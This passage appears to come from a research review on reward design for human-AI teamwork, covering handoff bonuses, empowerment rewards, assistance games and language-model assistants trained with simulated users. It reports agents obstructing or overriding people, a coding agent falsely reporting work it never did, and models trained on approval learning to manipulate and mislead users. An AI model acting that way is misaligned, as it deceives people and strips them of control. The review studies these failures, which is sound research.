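An agent that maximises team reward has no reason to involve a person when working alone earns just as much, however varied its training partners are. Researchers have also tried changing the reward, so that agents earn points for cooperating, for giving the person more control over what happens, or for reaching a goal that only the person knows.

### Points for handoffs

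Biswas and colleagues took their count of constructive interdependence (handoffs that contribute to a soup) and added it to the reward:

$$r_{\text{modified}}=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\times r_{\text{teaming}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary team reward and $r_{\text{teaming}}$ is the count. The researchers trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million timesteps with this reward and, for comparison, with the task reward alone. For all three methods, constructive interdependence rose throughout training with the bonus but barely changed without it. Task reward was about the same either way. They call the experiment preliminary and ran it only in simulation, so we don't know whether the new agents would pick up more of the onions that people leave on the counter.

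The unchanged task reward fits poorly with their explanation of why agents ignore offers. If a shadowed equilibrium had kept agents from finding a better plan, those that learned to cooperate should have earned more task reward. It seems more likely that cooperating and working separately earn about the same, so a small bonus is enough to make agents cooperate. Longer training might still have revealed a gain.

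The bonus is small. If each handoff counts as 1, it earns 0.3 points. A team that serves 8 soups in 400 timesteps earns 0.4 points per timestep, so a handoff that delays it by even one timestep loses more points than it earns. A team that serves only one soup per game earns 0.05 points per timestep, so a handoff can make up for a delay of up to six timesteps. The bonus therefore has the most influence early in training and does little to distort the play of agents that already cook well.

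Sheng and Paleja tested a cruder bonus, which rewarded agents whenever one dropped an item and another picked it up shortly afterwards. In some runs, the agents kept exchanging items without making progress on the soup. In others, they largely ignored the bonus. One simple guard against repeated exchanges is to give the bonus only once per object. In the version of Overcooked that *NestRL* (2026) uses, all players receive 0.5 points only the first time one of them interacts with an object.

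Under Biswas and colleagues' non-looping condition, two cooks can earn the bonus only once per onion, so passing it back and forth earns no extra bonus. They can still make needless handoffs, such as passing an onion across the counter when the cook holding it is already next to a pot. At 0.3 points each, three such passes add 0.9 points to a 20-point soup. That is too little to worry about, but a much larger bonus could make needless handoffs worthwhile.

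The count also doesn't record who does the work. An agent could stand at the dispenser putting onions on the counter while the person carries them to the pot, fetches the dish and serves the soup. All three onions would earn the bonus, even though the person did most of the work.

Some useful help earns no reward. In a search-and-rescue example, a nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free up space, then takes it back later and uses it to treat a victim. The kit comes back in the same state, so the exchange doesn't count. Biswas and colleagues suggest adding a label to the kit's state to show that it was passed temporarily. Someone would then have to decide in advance which temporary transfers are useful, and if the label were applied too easily, agents would again be rewarded for passing objects back and forth pointlessly.

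### Points for the person's influence

A reward could instead measure what sidelining takes away, which is the person's influence over what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure, *empowerment*, in 2005:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(\vec a)}\ I(\vec A_T;\,S_T\mid s)$$

$\vec A_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions starting from state $s$, and $S_T$ is the state they lead to. $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about $S_T$. When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in $T$ actions.

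For example, a person on a grid can stay put or take one step in any of four directions. In the open, they can reach five squares, so their empowerment over one step is $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. With a heavy box on every side, they can reach only the square they are on, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1=0$ bits. If an assistant moves one box away, they have two options and 1 bit, and the assistant has helped without knowing where they want to go.

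Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts. In one test, four boxes surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded when the true goal was one of them, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't. With every square as a candidate, it succeeded 50% of the time. The failures came when it moved a box onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the box, and waiting gave the assistant no new evidence. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference had the right two candidates.

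Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that could not see the flags sometimes changed the player's commands. True empowerment would have been too slow to compute, so the researchers gave the copilot a bonus that was larger when the lander's final positions varied more across ten random simulated continuations. People landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus (p < 0.0001).

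Players also agreed more strongly that the new copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander higher too, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Comments suggest this was because the copilot steadied the lander partly by giving players less say over the side thrusters. Since the player and copilot shared control, the lander could become easier to control without the player having more influence over it.

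The bonus also caused problems when the researchers set $c_{\text{emp}}$ too high. The copilot then tended to override the player and hover, because the bonus rewards the ability to go anywhere and a craft loses that ability when it lands.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the most influence a person could have with the influence they actually have, given how they and the assistant behave. They call this *effective empowerment*:

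$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's current action and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The researchers trained networks to estimate this quantity from experience and used the estimate as the assistant's only reward, with no points for soup.

They also proved a link between influence and getting what one wants. Under certain assumptions,

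$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions and $J$ is the reward they achieve, averaged over all the goals they might have. Raising empowerment therefore raises a floor under $J$. But the proof assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. Most states of a kitchen contain no finished soup, so a high average is compatible with poor help for somebody who wants soup.

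Myers and colleagues tested their empowerment assistant in Overcooked, paired with a model that imitates human play. In Cramped Room, the assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for one that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 5 for AvE. In Coordination Ring, where every method did badly, the empowerment assistant scored 8.4 and the random one 6.0. The random assistant's score presumably came mostly from its partner's own cooking, so empowerment helped, but less than the comparison with AvE suggests.

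In one example from the ring, the clone put an onion in an empty pot and the assistant then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot would probably have produced a soup sooner, but adding to the first made the clone's onion matter more, which is what this reward favours.

An agent rewarded for the mutual information between the person's actions and the outcome could leave work undone so that the outcome depends on the person. Mutual information counts the person's power to ruin a soup as much as their power to make one. Suppose a pot holds two onions and the person is equally likely to add a third or wander off. If the agent adds the third onion itself, the soup gets made whatever the person does, so their action carries no information about the outcome. If the agent stands back, the person's action carries 1 bit of information, but the team makes only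 half as many soups on average.

Some goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, yet nobody would want an assistant to stop the couple from having children.

The researchers did not test this assistant with people. The best later evidence from people comes from programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete code only as far as another model could predict the text. A predictable line gives little information about where the program is going, so the assistant writes it and leaves the important decisions to the programmer.

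Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would rather use the new one (p = 0.015). It made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary one, and people accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. These results measure whether people liked and kept the suggestions, not whether they solved more problems. An assistant that interrupts less could do well on these measures for reasons that have little to do with empowerment.

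### Helping one person at another's expense

Designers of empowerment rewards also have to choose whose influence counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put an assistant on a small grid with two simulated people, a user and a bystander. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The bystander didn't count in either reward.

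They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and reward:

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment reward | Goal inference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
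| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% came from goal inference, where the assistant froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. With the empowerment reward, the bystander lost influence in at most 56% of layouts. The comparison with a random assistant also makes some cases look worse than they are. In one, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go that way. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander looked worse off with the trained assistant even though it hadn't taken any influence away from them.

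In one of the more harmful cases, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, so it pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Its reward included no term for obstructing anyone.

An obvious remedy is to count both people:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ J^E_U(\pi_A)+J^E_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J^E_U$ and $J^E_B$ are the user's and the bystander's empowerment, added up over a game. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where each person had to fetch a key before entering their goal. The assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In those 106 layouts, the joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached their goal more often, but the user reached theirs less often (p < 0.001 for both).

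Equal weights are only one choice, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is fair. To estimate a bystander's influence, an assistant also needs to know what the bystander can do, which is hard in a busy room. Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain also requires a choice of weights when two people are on the same team.

### Hiding the goal from the agent

Empowerment avoids the question of what the person wants. An *assistance game*, the setting that Emmons and colleagues studied, makes it the agent's central problem. The two players share a reward that depends on a goal $\theta$, which only the human knows at the start. Training looks for the agent policy that does best on average over the goals a person might have:

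$$\max_{\pi_R}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[J(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta)$ is the expected return when the person's goal is $\theta$. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$, but the agent's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what it has seen so far. This objective goes further than HSP because it rewards the agent according to the partner's own goal. HSP gave training partners private preferences but still rewarded the final agent with ordinary points.

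Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to watch before it acts. Suppose a person wants either onion or tomato soup, with equal probability. Helping with the right one earns 10 points and helping with the wrong one loses 10, so acting immediately averages 0. If waiting a moment costs 1 point but reveals the right soup 90% of the time, waiting averages $0.9\times10-0.1\times10-1=7$. An agent that is already 97% sure gets 9.4 by acting at once and at most 9 by waiting, so it goes ahead. (All these numbers are invented.)

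In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent to help people build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints. Both players gain 1 point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point when either makes a mistake.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a human model as the partner. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. It also had trouble distinguishing its own effect on the shared score from its partner's, much like the lazy agents that Sunehag and colleagues described.

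| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share the assistant built |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The adjusted version rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself and added a training signal for placing them correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks could be dangerous. The assistant can't earn a point for a block the person places, so it may have an incentive to stop the person from building. The change was meant to fix the assistant's laziness, but it would then have added a reason to sideline the person that the shared reward didn't contain.

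AssistanceZero uses the shared reward again, but with a different learning algorithm. One part of its network predicts the blueprint and another predicts the person's next action. The program uses these predictions to simulate many continuations and picks an action that leads to good ones. Separating the guess about the goal from the choice of action raised the assistant's share of the house from nothing to 27%, so the PPO assistant was idle because it had failed to learn how to help.

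Sixteen people then built a house five times, once for practice and once in each of four conditions. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after a person broke one or two.

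The researchers count fewer human actions as a success, which makes sense if the person wants a finished house, but someone who plays Minecraft because they enjoy building might see the same result as sidelining. The reward depends only on the blocks, so an assistant that worked out the whole blueprint at the start would have no reason to leave any blocks for the person to place.

An agent that misreads people will also pursue the wrong goal. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, a box ended up on top of the true goal, which shows what can happen when the agent's candidate goals don't include the right one or are too numerous. Laidlaw and colleagues got their best results with human models that combined imitation with planning and were based on recordings of only five people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games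 to language-model assistants that ask questions. Its tests include some of this difficulty, because the assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user it has to help.

Assistance games can give an agent an incentive to deceive. Emmons and colleagues found some in which the best policy hides information or even gives a false impression. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the agent's score depends on the real goal and not on the person's approval.

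### Which cause does each reward address?

Suppose again that an agent delivers 6 soups alone, but the team delivers 8 if it passes onions to a partner who reciprocates and 2 if the partner doesn't. Passing onions earns more reward on average when more than 67% of partners reciprocate. With three handoffs per soup, a bonus of 0.3 points per successful handoff lowers that threshold to about 63%. A failed handoff earns no bonus and still reduces deliveries. The bonus can therefore tip the choice when the two strategies earn about the same, and make cooperation slightly easier to discover, but it won't make passing worthwhile for agents whose partners usually ignore them.

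The bonus does even less when the reward itself favours working alone. If the agent delivers 6 soups by itself and the team delivers 5 with the person's help, cooperating loses 20 points. Even with four handoffs per soup, as in Forced Coordination, the bonus for the five soups adds only $20\times0.3=6$ points. The weight would have to exceed 1 for cooperating to earn more reward, and the team would then be giving up a soup in exchange for handoffs.

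An empowerment reward can also make the agent accept 5 soups. It addresses the objective more directly than the other two because it rewards the person's influence rather than the passing of objects. But the right weight is hard to find, as the hovering copilot showed, and the agent still has to learn how to cooperate.

In an assistance game, the agent's best choice depends on what the person wants. If they want as many soups as possible, the agent should work alone and make 6 rather than 5. If they would rather take part, it should accept 5, provided that its range of possible goals includes wanting to take part. The goals in the Minecraft study did not include this. Assistance games correct a reward that misrepresents the person's aim, but they make learning harder, because the agent has to discover the goal as well as how to help with it. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a new algorithm to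 overcome this difficulty. With it, the assistant and the human model together completed more of the house than the human model did alone.

Combining these rewards may work better than choosing one. Du and colleagues noticed that their goal-inference failures were easy to fix. When the person was waiting beside a box that covered their goal, switching to the empowerment reward would have led the assistant to move the box. An agent could help with a specific goal while the evidence for it is good, and otherwise keep out of the way and leave the person's options open.

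## Does the pattern carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service chatbot, is a program that writes text and can use tools, for example to edit a file or cancel an order. It is first trained on human writing, which gives it many human conventions that an agent trained by self-play in a simulated kitchen lacks. Developers seldom train it on a literal team reward, but two of the rewards they use are similar.

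One type of reward is for a shared outcome. The agent works on a task with a user, usually a simulated one, and earns points if the task succeeds. As with a soup delivery, the points are the same no matter who did the work. This could encourage an agent to sideline the user by making every decision itself, or to exploit the user by leaving them to find and fix its mistakes.

The other is a rating from the user, which rewards the agent based on what the user thinks of it. This could encourage over-accommodation, because people may like an agent that agrees with them. It could also encourage the agent to mislead the user, because bad work that looks good gets a good rating.

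### Scoring a reply by what happens next

If training scores each reply separately, a clarifying question earns little, because it doesn't solve anything yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j\mid g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j},f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's reply at turn $j$, $g$ is the user's goal, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, and $f$ is a possible continuation. A second language model plays the user to generate the continuations. The researchers looked only a few turns ahead to save computing time. The reward for a conversation is roughly

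$$R^*\approx R_{\text{ext}}-\min[\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1]+R_{\text{LLM}}$$

$R_{\text{ext}}$ measures success, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. The middle term penalises the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user reads and writes. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, guessing that the user wants lower-case text with common words removed. Another asks what the user wants. The code looks more helpful on its own, but the question receives a much higher reward once the simulated conversations continue, because the user's answer leads to code that passes every test.

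The token penalty includes the user's effort, which the Overcooked score doesn't. But it weights reading and typing equally per token, even though typing is much slower. A reply that is 60 tokens shorter but makes the user type 50 more still reduces the penalty.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the small model it was built from, or that same model with instructions to ask questions. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The paper's headline claim that satisfaction rose by 17.6% seems to come from this gap of 17.6 points. The shares who rated their document at least 8 were almost equal, at 91.4% and 88.5%.

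People also finished 10.4% sooner with CollabLLM than with the original model, so its questions seem to have saved more time than they took. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, which sometimes repeated its questions. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study counts time saved as a benefit, but someone who enjoys writing may not see it as one.

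### Does practice with a simulated user pay off?

CollabLLM was trained with a language model prompted to act like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model prompted to role-play. Another was the same model after further training on messages from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. Two judge models, which were given the user's aim, scored each conversation. The assistant had to infer that aim, as in an assistance game.

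In the human study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player.

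The role-player had taught its assistant something, but much of it worked only with the role-player:

| Assistant trained with | Score with role-player | Score with WildChat simulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| WildChat simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

This resembles the gap between an Overcooked agent's score with a copy of itself and its score with unfamiliar partners. The role-player and the assistant came from the same family of models, which makes the setup somewhat like self-play.

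Training with varied partners also helped language-model assistants, though less than training with a simulator built from human data. On a benchmark of real requests, each with a checklist, the untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the role-player, 57.7% with the role-player given random personalities, and 61.5% with the WildChat simulator. The researchers didn't test the assistant trained with random personalities on people. In Overcooked, training with varied partners worked better than training with a human model, but that model learned from far less data than WildChat provides.

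By contrast, people rated CollabLLM more highly, even though its simulated user was also a role-player. The two studies used different base models and rewards. People also compared two assistants directly in one study and rated a single assistant in the other. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. People also gave less information at once and were more likely to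 complain.

Training a simulator on human messages doesn't always fix this. One of the 31 simulators, UserLM, was also trained on WildChat, but it resembled people less than most of the general-purpose models did. It sometimes stopped acting as the customer. Training on WildChat may suit open-ended writing better than a task with detailed instructions.

Simulators can also represent some people worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks successfully for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were off by 11.7 points on average for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent that practised only with this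 simulator might leave the second group to do more of the adapting, but the researchers didn't train such an agent.

They also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this is a selection effect, because they classed a task as hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, and an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail all five about a third of the time.

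### When the user has work to do too

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes telecom tasks in which the agent can change a customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A single reward covers the agent's and the customer's actions, and depends on whether the phone works at the end. These tasks are the nearest equivalent to Forced Coordination, because the agent can't solve most of them without the customer.

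The researchers compared this with a version in which the agent also controlled the phone. Working through a simulated customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Those results are now out of date. The leading models score about 99%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, so working through the customer can lower their success rate by at most about one point. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in its main index with harder banking tasks.

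Agents can now guide a simulated customer through a repair almost perfectly, but the score doesn't measure how much they ask of the customer. An agent that needlessly has someone restart their phone five times still succeeds if the phone works in the end. Success with real people could also be lower, as it was on the original τ-bench.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people work with an agent based on GPT-4o to plan a trip, analyse data or write the related-work section of a research paper. Both could edit the shared workspace at any time, but cooperation was optional. People preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of trips, 74% of analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The agent working alone saw only the original request, so it couldn't learn what else the person wanted. People may also favour work they helped to make.

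The researchers measured how evenly the two shared the initiative:

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the agent's share of the messages that took the initiative, for example by directing the work. $H$ is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one side takes all the initiative. The trips scored 0.88, a split of about 70 to 30, and the literature sections scored 0.63, or about 84 to 16. $H$ is the same whichever side leads, so it doesn't show whether an agent sidelines people or leaves all the initiative to them.

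For the literature sections, other evidence suggests that the burden fell on the person. People often had to give the agent step-by-step instructions, and they rated the experience 3.06 out of 5, the lowest rating of the three tasks. Across the tasks, between 21% and 32% of people's actions were direct changes to the workspace. Some people may have been doing the parts they wanted to keep for themselves, and others may have been repairing the agent's work. To find out whether an agent takes over work that people want to do, researchers would have to ask people beforehand which parts they want to do.

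*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs agents with agents, so it is less direct evidence about people. In each of its 652 tasks, two coding agents each add one feature to the same program. They can exchange messages but can't see each other's code, and they succeed only if their combined code passes the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features itself.

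The messages reduced clashes between edits but didn't significantly improve success. The researchers examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had said it was doing and 32% to broken promises. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the combined code. This misled its partner, though nothing suggests that the team gained from it.

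A single agent also sees all the code, so the comparison measures the difficulty of working separately as well as poor teamwork. A pair of human programmers with the same restrictions would be a fairer comparison. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

None of these benchmark results shows what agents learn from a shared reward, because the researchers tested existing models without training them to maximise the benchmark's score.

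### When the user's approval is the reward

Training on user ratings can reward behaviour that training on a shared outcome discourages. In the CUDA example, where the installation works half the time, showing the error log gives the better shared outcome. Suppose instead that the reward is the user's immediate rating, and that users give 5 stars if they see a success, 1 if they see an error and 4 if they see no log (invented numbers). Showing the log averages 3 stars and hiding it averages 4, so training on ratings favours hiding it.

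Two experiments from 2024 found that training on approval can have this kind of effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues had people check models' answers in a limited time. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

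More recent work still uses approval as a reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward directly from the simulated user. Its assistants met more of the requirements on a benchmark than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, so assistants can learn useful behavior from approval. But a checklist for a single reply wouldn't show whether an assistant had learned to manipulate people over a longer conversation.

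The customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues gives another reason for caution. People rated as successful 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check and about 67% of those that passed. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what people care about, and the benchmark has known errors. However, some people may have believed that the agent had completed their request when it hadn't. Training on their ratings would then reinforce the agent's mistake.

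These findings are evidence about training on user approval, not team reward. The models in the 2024 experiments could gain from a user's false belief even when the user was worse off. When the model and user share an outcome, a false belief increases the model's reward only if it improves the result for both, as in the example of the lie about the graphics processor. But if developers measure the outcome by asking the user whether the task succeeded, the reward is again a user rating, and the distinction disappears.

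### Which lessons carry over?

Any learner, including a language model, is subject to the argument that team reward gives an agent no reason to involve a partner it doesn't need.

The argument about learning traps probably applies too. Asking a question is like passing an onion across the counter, since it has an immediate downside and helps only if the other side responds well. A model that asks bad questions early in training may stop asking before it learns to ask good ones. CollabLLM looks ahead, so a useful question gets credit for its later benefits. But CollabLLM's success doesn't show that the original model was caught in such a trap, because scoring each reply separately would discourage questions anyway.

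The lesson about training partners has the best direct support. Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user and then tested the assistants with people, which is the same kind of evidence the Overcooked experiments provide.

The central claim about sidelining and exploitation remains untested in language models. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same simulated user. One copy would receive reward only for the shared outcome, and the other would also receive a reward for the user's influence, like the one Ellis and colleagues used for their coding assistant. People would say in advance which parts of a job they wanted to do themselves, then do similar jobs with each copy. Researchers could measure how often each copy did those parts without being asked, and how much of the checking and correcting it left to the person.
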